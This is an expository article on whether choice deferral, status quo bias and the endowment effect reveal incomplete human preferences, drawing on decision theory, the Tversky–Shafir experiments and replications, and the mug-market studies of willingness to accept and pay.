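# Choice deferral, status quo bias and the endowment effect as evidence of incomplete human preferences

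## What does it mean for a preference to be incomplete, and how could it show?

Psychologists and economists have observed three habits in how people choose. Choice deferral means declining to pick any of the offered options for now. Status quo bias is the tendency to keep the current or default option more often than its merits seem to explain. The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more when one owns it, so that people ask more to give up a mug than they would pay for the same one. Researchers often explain these habits by loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Other possible explanations are inattention, noise in people's answers, and the effort of thinking or switching.

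People may also sometimes have no ranking to act on. Someone comparing two jobs may find neither better and still not think them equally good. Economists call such preferences incomplete. The idea is about as old as modern utility theory. In a passage quoted at the start of Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern thought it conceivable, and perhaps more realistic, that a person can neither say which of two options he prefers nor call them equally desirable. Whether choice deferral, status quo bias and the endowment effect are evidence of incomplete preferences depends on what exactly incompleteness means, and on whether it would produce behaviour that the other explanations would not.

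### Better, worse, equal or unranked

A preference relation is a person's ranking of options in pairs. Its basic statement is "x ranks at least as high as y", which economists write x ≽ y. Four cases follow:

- If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, x is better.
- If y ≽ x holds and x ≽ y does not, y is better.
- If both hold, the person is indifferent: x and y are exactly equally good.
- If neither holds, x and y are unranked.

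Completeness is the assumption that a person can rank any two options, even if only as equally good. Transitivity is the assumption that anyone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. Economists often define rationality as these two assumptions together, and Nielsen and Rigotti point out that a standard graduate textbook does so in its first definition.

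Completeness has long had doubters. Lederman (2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Aumann thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard that people ought to meet.

Indifference is easy to confuse with a gap in preferences, because a person in either state may say "I don't mind". A small improvement to one option can help distinguish them. If two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one makes it the better option, whereas unranked options may stay unranked after a slight improvement. The economist Michael Mandler, in *Marginal Utility Matters*, the introduction to his book on choice without complete preferences, adds that exact ties should be very rare. On the textbook assumptions that more is better and that rankings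 do not jump, indifferent pairs make up a tiny share of all possible pairs. Yet people often say they are indifferent, as in Mandler's example of two people picking a film who each tell the other to choose. He concludes that most such people are failing to rank the films. The inference is reasonable but a bit quick, since people also say "I don't mind" out of politeness, or because the stakes are too low to bother about.

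### A ranking built from several scorings

A gap can arise when a person is of several minds. Mandler describes someone who finds several candidate rankings reasonable and commits to a judgement only where all of them put the options in the same order. The condition is easiest to write with utility functions, which are rules that give each option a number, higher for better. Let U be the set of utility functions that the person finds reasonable. Then:

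x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

This is called a unanimity, or multi-utility, representation. If U contains a single function, the person can rank every pair. If two functions in U rank a pair in opposite orders, the person leaves that pair unranked.

Suppose a tenant scores flats on location and space. Flat A scores 5 for location and 2 for space, written (5, 2). Flat B scores (2, 5). Flat A+ has the same space as A but a slightly better location, so it scores (6, 2). The tenant takes a weighted sum of the two scores but cannot say precisely how much location matters. Any weight on location from 0.3 to 0.7 seems reasonable, with the remainder going to space.

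| Flat | Location, space | Score at weight 0.3 | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| A+ | (6, 2) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| B | (2, 5) | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

A+ scores higher than A at every weight on location, so the tenant ranks A+ above A. B scores higher than A at weights below 0.5 and lower at weights above 0.5, so the tenant ranks neither above the other. A+ scores higher than B only when the weight exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43), and the tenant also regards some lower weights as reasonable, so A+ and B are unranked too.

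Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, worked out what conditions a person's preferences must meet for such a set of functions to exist and found them "surprisingly weak", except when the set must be finite.

The tenant's difficulty is one of taste. The theory of this case goes back to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962), which rebuilt the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory of choice between lotteries without assuming that people can compare every pair. In Nielsen and Rigotti's summary of Aumann's approach, the probabilities are known and there is a set of utility functions. One lottery ranks at least as high as another if and only if its expected utility (the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities) is at least as high under every function in the set. Aumann (1964), in a correction under the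 same title, reported that one of the theorems was false as stated and gave extra conditions under which it holds. Later authors extended and clarified the approach, and the if-and-only-if rule owes as much to them as to Aumann.

Preferences can also be incomplete because beliefs are unsettled. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002) gives a person a single utility function but a set of probability distributions. The person prefers x to y only if x has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Suppose one person puts the chance of rain between 20 and 50 per cent, and another between 40 and 70. They disagree, but they will not bet with each other, because Bewley's condition for a bet is that one person's lowest probability exceeds the other's highest. He thought this more realistic than the orthodox theory, in which people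 who disagree should bet constantly.

The same indecision can have either source. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of someone who can't choose between two insurance policies. This person may not know how likely they are to fall ill, or how much risk they are willing to bear. Medical information could help them estimate their chance of falling ill, but it wouldn't tell them how much risk they are willing to bear.

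### Why a forced choice hides a gap

So far "preference" has meant judged preference, which is what a person thinks is better for them, whether or not they ever act on it. Economists more often mean revealed preference, the ranking that an observer infers from a person's choices. Thomas Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* cites a review that found 30 definitions in the literature, but only the contrast between judgement and choice matters for detecting gaps in a person's preferences.

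Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, separate the two by giving each person two rankings. The first contains only the comparisons that the person finds easy and is sure of. It is transitive, it may have gaps, and nobody else can observe it. The second records the person's observed choices from every pair. It is complete by construction, because the person picks something from each pair, but it need not be transitive. Where the person is sure, the second ranking must agree with the first.

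In a forced choice, the tenant must pick A or B and cannot abstain or postpone. Suppose they take A, and the observer records that A ranks above B. A second tenant, who is certain that location deserves a weight of 0.6, scores A at 3.8 and B at 3.2 and also takes A, so the two records are identical. By Szpilrajn's theorem, any transitive ranking with gaps has at least one completion, meaning a complete ranking that keeps all the original judgements and fills the gaps. Someone who fills every gap in line with one completion will therefore look exactly like someone who never had gaps.

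Bewley considers offering a person a small bribe to reverse their choice, but this does little to show whether the options were unranked. If the person accepts, an observer can call the options nearly equal, and if they refuse, the observer can call the original choice a real preference. Bewley concluded that incomparability looks like an empty category when judged by choices alone, and he took this as a reason not to define preference as choice.

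Several choices together are more informative. If the tenant takes A over B on Monday, B over A+ on Tuesday and A+ over A on Wednesday, no fixed, complete and transitive ranking can produce all three picks. A gap in the ranking that the tenant fills differently from day to day can produce them, but so can a slip or a change of mind about location. This is partly why Nielsen and Rigotti ran an experiment in which people could skip the comparisons they felt unable to make.

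### The small-improvement test

The usual way to tell a gap in preferences from indifference is to improve one option slightly and ask again. Raleigh traces this test to Leonard Savage's work on decision theory in 1954, and the argument against completeness to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. The argument's best-known defender is the philosopher Ruth Chang. Her example is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a philosopher, described so that neither seems better. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, the legal career is better than it was, but it does not seem to follow that it is better than philosophy.

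The tenant ranks neither flat A nor flat B above the other, and ranks A+ above A but not above B. If A and B were exactly equal, then by transitivity the tenant would also have to rank A+ above B. So A and B are not equal, and since neither is better, they are unranked.

The test works in only one direction, because A+ ranking above B would not have shown that A and B were tied. Take a tenant whose reasonable weights run only from 0.45 to 0.55. A and B are still unranked, but A+ now scores at least 3.8 and B at most 3.65, so A+ ranks above B at every weight. An experimenter who uses large improvements will therefore miss narrow gaps like this one. The original tenant's gap is wider, since A's location score would have to rise from 5 to 9 before A matched or beat B at every weight.

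Raleigh objects to the transitivity step. The tenant's answers are inconsistent with transitivity and completeness taken together, and the standard argument assumes transitivity and rejects completeness. Someone who wants to keep completeness can give an equally valid argument against transitivity. The tenant must rank A and B somehow, and neither is better, so they are equal. But A+ is better than A and not better than B, so transitivity fails. Some authors have offered versions of the standard argument that do not list transitivity as a premise, but Raleigh shows that these still rely on it. They write "A = B" and then substitute B for A in other comparisons, as though "equally good" meant "identical".

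The standard separate argument for keeping transitivity is the money pump, in which a person with circular preferences pays a little for each of a series of trades and ends up where they began. Raleigh regards this argument as contested. A person who sees the pump coming might refuse a trade, and he adds that money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, which makes them a poor basis for choosing between transitivity and completeness. Mandler says his own argument for transitivity does not assume completeness. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity, but he objects that the small-improvement argument does nothing to support keeping it.

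The objection is serious for philosophers who want to prove that a rational person can have incomplete preferences. It matters less for explaining deferral, status quo bias and the endowment effect. Whichever assumption one gives up, the tenant's answers do not come from a complete and transitive ranking. Mandler even says that the label matters little. One may call unranked options "indifferent", but indifference is then no longer transitive.

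The orthodox picture could still be right if the tenant is mistaken or unsure. The tenant may notice A+'s extra point for location when comparing it with A, but overlook it when comparing A+ with a flat as different as B. Or the tenant may have a ranking but not have worked it out yet. Raleigh cites Donald Regan, who held that a fully rational person in Chang's position should say only that she is uncertain which career is better. An uncertain tenant gives the same answers as one with a real gap in their preferences, so a single round of the test cannot distinguish them.

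### What a gap would predict

A gap in a person's preferences does not determine what they will do, so any prediction needs a rule for acting without a ranking. Bewley assumed inertia, which means that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it. He was explicit that this is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it. Mandler goes further and argues that keeping the status quo protects such a person from harm. If people can wait, a gap between A and B predicts that they will put off that choice more often than a choice between A and A+, and that replacing A with A+ in the choice against B will not reliably end the delay. If they already hold one of the flats and follow Bewley's rule, a tenant in A will turn down B, and a tenant in B will turn down both A and A+. If they are trading a thing for money, a gap predicts a range of prices at which they rank neither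 the thing nor the money higher, so their lowest selling price will be above their highest buying price.

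## Do people put off choosing because they cannot rank the options?

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop to buy his children an encyclopedia. He found it hard to choose between the two attractive ones there and bought neither, although he would happily have bought one if it had been the only one in the shop. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, use the story to illustrate choice deferral. A gap in Schelling's preferences would explain it: he ranked each encyclopedia above having none, but neither above the other. Experiments can test whether other people behave the same way, but they also have to rule out other reasons for hesitating.

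### Tversky and Shafir's experiments

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir ran several such experiments for *Choice Under Conflict* (1992). In one, students imagined they wanted a CD player and were passing a shop with a one-day clearance sale. One group could buy a popular Sony for $99 or wait until they had learned more about the models. A second group could also buy a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, well below its list price. A third, smaller group was offered the Sony and an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105.

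| Players on sale | Students | Bought the Sony | Bought the Aiwa | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony at $99 | 121 | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony at $99, better Aiwa at $169 | 124 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony at $99, inferior Aiwa at $105 | 62 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Offering an attractive Aiwa alongside the Sony made more students wait, but offering an inferior Aiwa did not. The Sony and the attractive Aiwa are like the tenant's flats A and B, because each is better in one respect. The Sony and the inferior Aiwa are like A+ and A.

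In another experiment, participants read a list of 12 gambles and then had to choose between two gambles, but they could pay $1 to add another drawn at random from the list. Some were offered a 65 per cent chance of $15 or a 30 per cent chance of $35. Others were offered the same 65 per cent chance of $15 or a 65 per cent chance of $14, which is plainly worse. A parallel version used student apartments. In one pair, the cheaper apartment was farther from campus ($290 a month and 25 minutes away, against $350 and 7 minutes). In the other pair, both apartments were 25 minutes away but one cost $40 more. Averaged over gambles and apartments, participants asked for another option 64 per cent of the time when the two on offer involved a trade-off, and 40 per cent of the time when one was plainly better.

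### What a complete ranking allows

If every student has a complete ranking that includes waiting, a student buys when the best player on sale ranks above waiting. Adding the better Aiwa cannot make the best available player worse, so anyone who would have bought the Sony on its own will buy one of the two players, and the share who wait cannot go up. This holds even if students have different tastes, because the groups should be alike on average. It also holds if students' opinions are noisy, as long as the noise in their opinions of the Sony and of waiting is the same whether or not the Aiwa is there.

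The argument about search is similar. Let b be the value of the best gamble on offer and v the value of the one that the draw adds. The average gain from a draw, before paying the $1, is

E[max(v − b, 0)],

the expected amount by which the new gamble beats the best old one. The 65 per cent chance of $15 was in both menus, so b was at least as high in the pair with a trade-off, and the gain from searching was no higher. People with complete rankings should not have paid for another gamble more often there. But they did.

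Both arguments hold only if waiting or searching has the same value in every condition, and in the CD-player experiment it may not. Two bargains in one shop could suggest that there are more elsewhere, as Shafir and colleagues acknowledge. The option to wait was also worded to promise that the student would learn more, and learning is worth more when it could change the decision.

Suppose the tenant has a complete ranking but has not worked it out yet, and the right weight on location seems equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. If she takes A or B now, her expected score is 3.5. If she works out the weight first, she can take whichever flat scores 4.1, so waiting is worth 0.6 to her. Waiting is worth 0.45 when she is choosing between A+ and B, and nothing when she is choosing between A and A+, since A+ wins at either weight. If the delay itself lowers her score by less than 0.45, she will put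 off both choices involving B and settle the other one at once, as a tenant with a permanent gap in her preferences could also do.

The gamble experiment is less open to this explanation. Participants had already seen the whole list, and one more gamble from it would have told them little about their own taste for risk. Tversky and Shafir also ran a version with real payoffs and nothing to wait for. They paid 80 students $1.50 to fill in a questionnaire, then let half of them swap the money for a metal Zebra pen. The other half could swap it for either the Zebra or a pair of plastic Pilot pens. Each prize normally cost a little over $2. When only the Zebra was offered, 75 per cent swapped, but when both prizes were offered, only 47 per cent did. If the students had a complete ranking and a fixed value for the money, adding a second prize could not have made them less likely to swap. However,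 keeping the $1.50 is closer to staying with a default than to putting off a choice.

Shafir and colleagues think these results arise because people look for a reason that would justify a choice and hold back when they can't find a good one, rather than because their preferences have gaps. The two explanations usually predict the same behaviour, but another of Tversky and Shafir's experiments helps to separate them. Students imagined having just sat a tough exam and seeing a cheap holiday in Hawaii on an offer that was about to expire. Of those who imagined that they had passed, 54 per cent bought the holiday, as did 57 per cent of those who imagined that they had failed. When the result was still a day away, only 32 per cent bought it, and 61 per cent paid a non-refundable $5 to put off the decision until they knew. For a student who would want the holiday after either result, buying is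 better at any probability of passing, so the student should buy now even under Bewley's cautious rule, on which a person acts only if every reasonable belief favours acting. If many such students paid to wait, as Shafir and colleagues believe, then people sometimes defer without any gap in their preferences, merely because they do not yet know which reason they will be acting on.

### Do the results replicate?

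The original samples were small. With groups of that size, the rise in waiting from 34 to 46 per cent is only about 1.9 standard errors, and the difference between 66 and 73 per cent buying the Sony could easily be due to chance.

Dhar (1997) found support for this in the seven studies of *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*. In the first, 190 students made imaginary purchases of speakers, answering machines, laptops and electric shavers, and could always decline to choose. Some saw a single attractive product, while others saw it with a second one that a separate group of students had rated about as attractive. Deferral rose by 12 per cent when the second product was added. Whether the two products differed on two features or on four made no significant difference. Dhar concluded that people hesitate because the options are close in overall attractiveness, rather than because there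 are many trade-offs to make. He distinguished this indecision from indifference. The effect of closeness shrank when participants had first practised putting a money value on the trade-offs, which suggests that at least some of them had a ranking they could work out.

The evidence now looks much weaker. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2023), Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson reanalyzed the published data and ran 40 new replications with 26,703 participants. Itamar Simonson had co-written *Reason-based choice* thirty years earlier. Some replications repeated the original designs and others tested the same idea in a new form. They covered the comparison of one option with two that trade off, the comparison of a trade-off with a plainly better option, and Mary Frances Luce's 1998 finding that people defer more when trade-offs are difficult than when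 they are easy. The results cast doubt on all this work. The researchers conclude that finding a robust association between conflict and deferral would take further research, but they do not claim that conflict has no effect.

These replications outweigh the 1992 percentages because they had more than 26,000 participants, while the original experiments had a few hundred students. They leave the question open, and they somewhat weaken the case for incomplete preferences. If people often had gaps in their preferences between ordinary consumer products, and usually responded by waiting, then pairs with a trade-off should have reliably produced more waiting. So either such gaps are less common than the early studies suggested, or people who have them often just pick something. The second possibility is compatible with incomplete preferences, but it would make the rate of deferral a poor measure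 of how common gaps are.

### Two rules for choosing with gaps

The economist Georgios Gerasimou has proposed several rules for what people do when they cannot rank all the options. In a simple one, which he uses as an example in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (2012), a person chooses an option only if they prefer it to everything else on the menu, and otherwise chooses nothing. We can relax this rule slightly, requiring only that the option rank at least as high as every other, and call the result the rule of dominant choice. Under this rule, an exact tie does not stop anyone choosing, and a person with a complete ranking never defers.

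Applied to the flats, it works like this:

1. From A and A+, the tenant takes A+, which ranks above A.
2. From A and B, she takes nothing, because neither ranks at least as high as the other.
3. From A+ and B, she takes nothing either. The small improvement has not closed the gap.
4. From all three, she still takes nothing. A+ ranks above A but not above B, and B ranks above neither of the others.

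If A is the only flat available, there is no other flat to compare it with, so she takes it (assuming she wants a flat at all). The rule therefore reproduces the pattern in the CD-player experiment: buying when there is only one option, waiting when two options trade off, and buying when one of the two is plainly better.

Gerasimou records a deferral as an empty choice and applies the usual consistency conditions only when the person does choose. The alternative is to give "no flat" a place in the ranking like any other option, which Gerasimou argues is misleading when the cause of deferral is a gap in the person's preferences. The tenant takes A+ when she is offered A and A+, so she appears to rank A+ above no flat. When she is offered A+ and B, she takes neither, and now appears to rank no flat above A+. An observer would call her inconsistent, but she followed the same rule and had the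 same preferences both times, and the second time no option met the rule.

Under dominant choice, deferral generally becomes more common as menus grow. Suppose a very cautious tenant ranks one flat above another only if it is better in both location and space, and the two qualities are unrelated across the flats she sees. With n flats on the menu, she chooses only if the flat with the best location also has the most space. The chance of that is 1/n, so she defers with probability 1 − 1/n, which is 50 per cent with two flats, 67 per cent with three and 83 per cent with six. She would probably defer more often in a real market, because larger flats tend to be in worse places. But adding a flat can also end deferral. If a flat that scores (7, 7) joins the menu of A, A+ and B, it ranks above all three and is chosen.

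Gerasimou's other rule, partial dominance, leads to nearly the opposite result for large menus. In *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model* (2015), he assumes that a person facing several options takes one if nothing on the menu ranks above it and it ranks above at least one other. The person defers only when no two options are ranked against each other. For pairs, the predictions are the same as before. But from A, A+ and B the tenant now takes A+, because it ranks above A and nothing ranks above it. She passes over B because it ranks above nothing. The very cautious tenant defers under this rule only if the order of the flats by space is the exact reverse of their order by location. The probability of this is 1 in n!, where n! is the number of ways of ordering n flats. She therefore defers half the time with two flats, one time in six with three, and one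 time in 720 with six.

| Menu | Dominant choice | Partial dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+ | takes A+ | takes A+ |
| A, B | defers | defers |
| A+, B | defers | defers |
| A, A+, B | defers | takes A+ |
| Six flats, very cautious tenant | defers 83% of the time | defers 0.14% of the time |

Some evidence supports partial dominance. It fits the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes the option that beats it more popular. In an experiment that Shafir and colleagues describe, 36 per cent of one group chose a Cross pen over $6. Another group could also choose a distinctly less attractive pen, and 46 per cent of them chose the Cross, although the difference is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Gerasimou also points to experiments by Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson from 2003, which found a stronger attraction effect when people were free not to choose. But in a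 forthcoming commentary, Evangelidis reports nine preregistered replications of the 2003 studies that support only some of their hypotheses. In these replications, the option not to choose did not systematically draw people away from particular alternatives.

Two sensible rules applied to the same gaps in preferences therefore give different results for a menu of three flats, and the difference is much larger for a menu of six. Finding no extra deferral in large menus would be evidence against dominant choice, but not against gaps in preferences.

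### Low value, lack of time and high stakes

People also put off choosing because they don't much like the options. In these cases waiting works like an ordinary option with its own value, so a complete ranking is enough to explain the deferral. In *Decide To Defer*, a conference poster on 45 participants, Su (2023) found that people deferred more when options were similar to one another and when they were low in value, and that average value was the strongest predictor. The sample is small, but Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, list several earlier studies that also found more deferral when options were low in value.

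Gaps in preferences alone don't easily explain this. If both flats gain a point on each quality, A becomes (6, 3) and B becomes (3, 6). The tenant still can't rank them, and still defers under either of Gerasimou's rules. If people defer less when both options improve, something besides the gap is affecting their choice. Perhaps they settle for an option that is good enough even when they can't say it is the best.

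Bhatia and Mullett also describe a 1996 finding by Dhar and Steven Sherman that creates a different difficulty. People defer more when the options share their good features and differ in their bad ones than when they share their bad features and differ in their good ones, even when the totals are the same. If a person adds up weighted features, the shared ones cancel out. Each pair then presents a trade-off between the remaining features, and it is not obvious why one trade-off should leave a wider gap than the other. The finding is easier to explain if people pay more attention to the features that differ, and dislike committing themselves when what they notice is mostly bad.

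Bhatia and Mullett explain deferral as the result of running out of time. In the models they use, a person's attention moves among the features of the options, building up support for each option. The person chooses when support for one option reaches a threshold, and defers if none reaches it before a time limit. Support builds quickly for an option that is better in every respect, but can take much longer to reach the threshold when the options trade off against each other. Bhatia and Mullett show that adding a time limit to an existing model of choice reproduces eight known findings about deferral, including the effects of low value and of shared features. They then found the link between slow decisions and deferral in an experiment in which people chose both with and without the option to defer. According to Medical Xpress (2016), decisions that had not happened within about 3.5 seconds,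 on average, were unlikely to happen at all. Sudeep Bhatia told the outlet that the limit would vary with the importance of the choice, and that people would take longer to choose a car.

The time limit and incomplete preferences can both explain the same deferral. A tenant who keeps switching her attention between location and space may run out of time because she has not settled how much each matters to her. Giving people longer to think would help distinguish the two explanations. A longer limit should reduce deferral if the tenant has a ranking and only needs time to find it, but it would not remove a real gap in her preferences.

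In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis found across five studies that time pressure reduced deferral when the options conflicted and made no difference when they did not. If the simplest version of the time-limit explanation were right, people in a hurry would run out of time, and so defer, more often. Dhar and Nowlis think that hurried people instead switch to a cruder rule, in which strength in one feature does not have to make up for weakness in another. A tenant who decides by location alone, for example, temporarily has a complete ranking. Shafir and colleagues describe a 1975 study by Paul Slovic in which participants adjusted gift packages of cash and coupons until two seemed equally attractive, then chose between them a week later. In one such pair, 88 per cent chose the package that was better on whichever of the two, cash or coupons, they considered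 more important. People can quickly fill a gap in their ranking with this kind of tie-breaker, which may partly explain why conflict does not reliably produce deferral.

People also put off a decision more often when it is more important, even if the options are the same. Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015), in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, asked 200 people to imagine receiving a letter from their employer about retirement plans. They could join the most popular plan or look up others and decide later. When the decision would affect 80 per cent of their retirement income, 87 per cent put it off, compared with 69 per cent when it would affect 3 per cent. In a further experiment, the researchers told 302 people that they could switch plans or quit at any time, so joining at once would not limit their later choices. Even then, 79 per cent put off the more important decision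 and 65 per cent the less important one. Later experiments found the same tendency when deferring was risky and when it cost money. Krijnen and colleagues conclude that people treat importance itself as a signal to take more time.

A gap that widens with the stakes might explain this, but a fixed gap cannot, since the plan on offer did not change. Suppose the tenant considers only weights on location between 0.45 and 0.55 when she needs a flat for a month, but all weights from 0.3 to 0.7 when she is signing a ten-year lease. She will then take A+ over B for the month but hesitate over the lease. She will take A+ over A in both cases, because it wins at every weight. Similarly, in Krijnen and colleagues' seventh experiment, importance had no effect on deferral when one option was clearly dominant. Their fifth and sixth experiments fit less well, because the effect of importance did not depend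 on how much the options conflicted, whereas a widening gap should matter most when the options are hard to compare.

### Larger menus

Some studies have found choice overload, in which a larger set of options makes people choose less often or leaves them less satisfied. Gerasimou cites a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper as evidence, and lists overload separately from the difficulty of finding a dominant option. His partial-dominance rule excludes overload, because a longer menu is more likely to contain at least one pair that the person can rank, and one such pair is enough for a choice. Dominant choice predicts overload, because as more flats are added, the one with the best location is less likely to also be the largest.

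Search cost predicts overload without any gaps. Reading about 30 flats takes longer than reading about three, and a person with a perfectly complete ranking may decide that it isn't worth an evening. It would also lead people to keep a default more often when the menu is long. The two explanations do differ over which additions to a menu should cause trouble:

| Change to the menu | If the cause is a gap (dominant choice) | If the cause is search cost |
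|---|---|---|
| Add options that are plainly worse | no change | more deferral |
| Add one option that is plainly better than the rest | deferral ends | deferral continues if it is hard to find |
| Add options that trade off against the best one | more deferral | more deferral |
| Give people longer to look | little change | less deferral |

Most of the findings so far come from menus too short to show whether dominant choice or reading effort better explains deferral. As dominant choice predicts, adding the inferior Aiwa did not make students wait more, but one extra CD player takes only seconds to read about, so reading effort would probably not have made them wait more either. Dhar found that four differences between products caused no more deferral than two, which is mild evidence against reading effort, but that menu also had only two products.

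How the options differ also matters. Bhatia and Mullett report, from work by John Gourville and Dilip Soman among others, that people defer more when each option has features the others lack than when all the options vary along the same features. Flats that differ only in floor area are easier to compare than one with a garden, one with a garage and one with a view. Incompleteness predicts this fairly naturally, because a person is likely to have a firmer idea of what ten more square metres are worth than of how a garden compares with a garage. When the features are mixed, more ways of weighting them will seem reasonable, so more pairs will stay unranked. But a mixed list is also more work to read and remember, so an explanation based on the effort of searching predicts the same thing.

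Knowing how firm people's tastes are before they see the menu could help separate the two explanations. Someone who already has a firm weight for every feature has no gaps in their preferences, so under dominant choice they should never defer because a menu is long. They would still have to read the list, however. If people with firm tastes defer on long menus but not on short ones, the effort of searching is the better explanation. That explanation would gain further support if sorting the list by their own weights got them to choose.

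## Why do people ask more to give a thing up than they would pay to get it?

A gap in someone's ranking is easier to measure when one option is money, because an experimenter can raise the price gradually and see where the answers change. A person's willingness to accept (WTA) is the lowest price at which they would sell a thing, and their willingness to pay (WTP) is the highest price at which they would buy it. In standard theory the two should be nearly equal for anything cheap, but in experiments sellers usually ask at least twice what buyers will pay. The economist Richard Thaler named this the endowment effect in 1980, and the working paper *What Can I Get For It?* (2014) noted that there was still no agreed explanation.

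### The mug markets

The best-known evidence comes from *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990). In their first experiment, 44 Cornell students began by trading tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a value that differed from student to student. Half the students owned a token and half could buy one, and each student marked on a list of prices whether they would trade at each price. If owning a thing does not change its value, about half the tokens should change hands, because handing them out at random leaves about half with people who value them at less than the going price. Over three rounds the students made 33 trades, exactly as theory predicted.

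The experimenters then gave every second student a Cornell mug, which cost $6 in the campus bookstore, and ran four more markets under the same trading rules. In theory, the students should have made 11 trades a round, but they made four, one, two and two. The median seller wanted $5.25 in every round, while the median buyer offered $2.75 at first and $2.25 after that, so practice did not narrow the gap. The students probably hadn't just misread the form or haggled out of habit, since either should have reduced trading in the token markets too. The effort of trading doesn't explain much either, because Kahneman and colleagues calculated that a 25-cent commission per trade would hardly have changed the results.

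Two later experiments added a group of choosers, who had no mug and chose at each price between receiving a mug and receiving the cash.

| Median value of a mug | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Fraser University, 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| University of British Columbia, 117 students | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers faced the same outcomes, because each would go home with either a mug or the cash. But the sellers wanted at least twice as much cash as the choosers did.

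Jack Knetsch found the same reluctance in 1989 without using money. As Kahneman and colleagues describe it, he gave the students in one class a mug and later offered to swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate, and 89 per cent kept the mug. In a second class he started with the chocolate, and 10 per cent swapped it for a mug. In a third class, where students chose between the two, 56 per cent took the mug.

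Suppose the classes had similar tastes and everyone followed Bewley's rule of status quo maintenance, giving up what they had only for something they ranked higher. Then 10 per cent ranked the mug higher, 11 per cent ranked the chocolate higher, and the other 79 per cent ranked neither higher and would have kept whichever they were holding. It is hard to believe that four in five students had no ranking between a mug and a chocolate bar, so some of them probably had another reason for keeping what they had.

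### How large is the gap?

Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies. For each experiment, they divided the mean amount people asked to give a thing up (WTA) by the mean amount people would pay to get it (WTP). The average ratio was 7.17, but a few very large ratios pulled it up, and the median was 2.60. The ratio depended heavily on what people were valuing.

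| Type of good | Average WTA/WTP ratio | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods and others without a market | 10.41 | 46 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 | 32 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 | 59 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 | 25 |
| Getting money or goods sooner or later | 1.95 | 39 |

Careless methods do not seem to explain the gap. Experiments with real payments found ratios much like those with imaginary ones, and procedures that gave people an incentive to answer honestly produced higher ratios than other procedures. The averages for particular goods are less certain. *Valuing healthcare goods and services* (2020), a later meta-analysis, found an adjusted ratio of only 1.70 for healthcare, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.42 to 2.02, and this result depended considerably on how the researchers handled answers of zero.

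Part of the gap could be an income effect, a change in what people will pay because they are richer or poorer. A student who has just received a free mug is slightly richer than one who hasn't. Franciosi and colleagues (1996) raised this as a problem for one of the 1990 mug experiments, in which the median selling price was $5.75 and the median buying price was $2.25. But the effect should be tiny. Even if every extra dollar of wealth raised the value a student put on a mug by one cent, which is a generous assumption, a free $6 mug would raise that value by only six cents, compared with a gap of $3.50.

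The choosers answer this objection better, because they were exactly as well off as the sellers. In another experiment, Kahneman and colleagues arranged an earlier round of bargaining so that the potential buyers of a chocolate bar gained $3.14 more, on average, than the owners. Only seven of the 35 pairs traded the chocolate, compared with the 17.5 expected by chance.

Income matters more when the stakes are high. People's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid a risk of death, but not what they can ask to accept one. Even so, income is unlikely to be the main cause of the pattern across goods. An income effect should make the ratio of WTA to WTP rise as the sums get larger, but Horowitz and McConnell found that it fell by about one point for every $200 increase in mean WTP.

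### Loss aversion

Kahneman and colleagues explained the gap by loss aversion. Suppose someone would value a mug at v dollars if nothing counted as a loss, and gives losses λ times the weight of equal gains. The prices then follow:

- A seller loses the mug and gains cash, so the lowest acceptable price is λv.
- A chooser gains one thing or the other, so takes the cash at any price above v.
- A buyer gains the mug and loses cash, so pays at most v/λ. If the buyer does not feel ordinary spending as a loss, the limit is v.

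With v at $3.50 and λ at 2, the predicted prices are $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $1.75 for buyers. The medians at the University of British Columbia were $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00. At Simon Fraser, buyers offered nearly as much as choosers, which fits the version in which spending money is not a loss. Loss aversion also explains the result with tokens. A token is only a claim to cash, so selling it for more than it is worth feels like a gain, just as nobody minds giving up a $5 bill for $6. If Knetsch's students counted losses double, the 79 per cent who would have kept either item were those who valued neither at more than twice the other.

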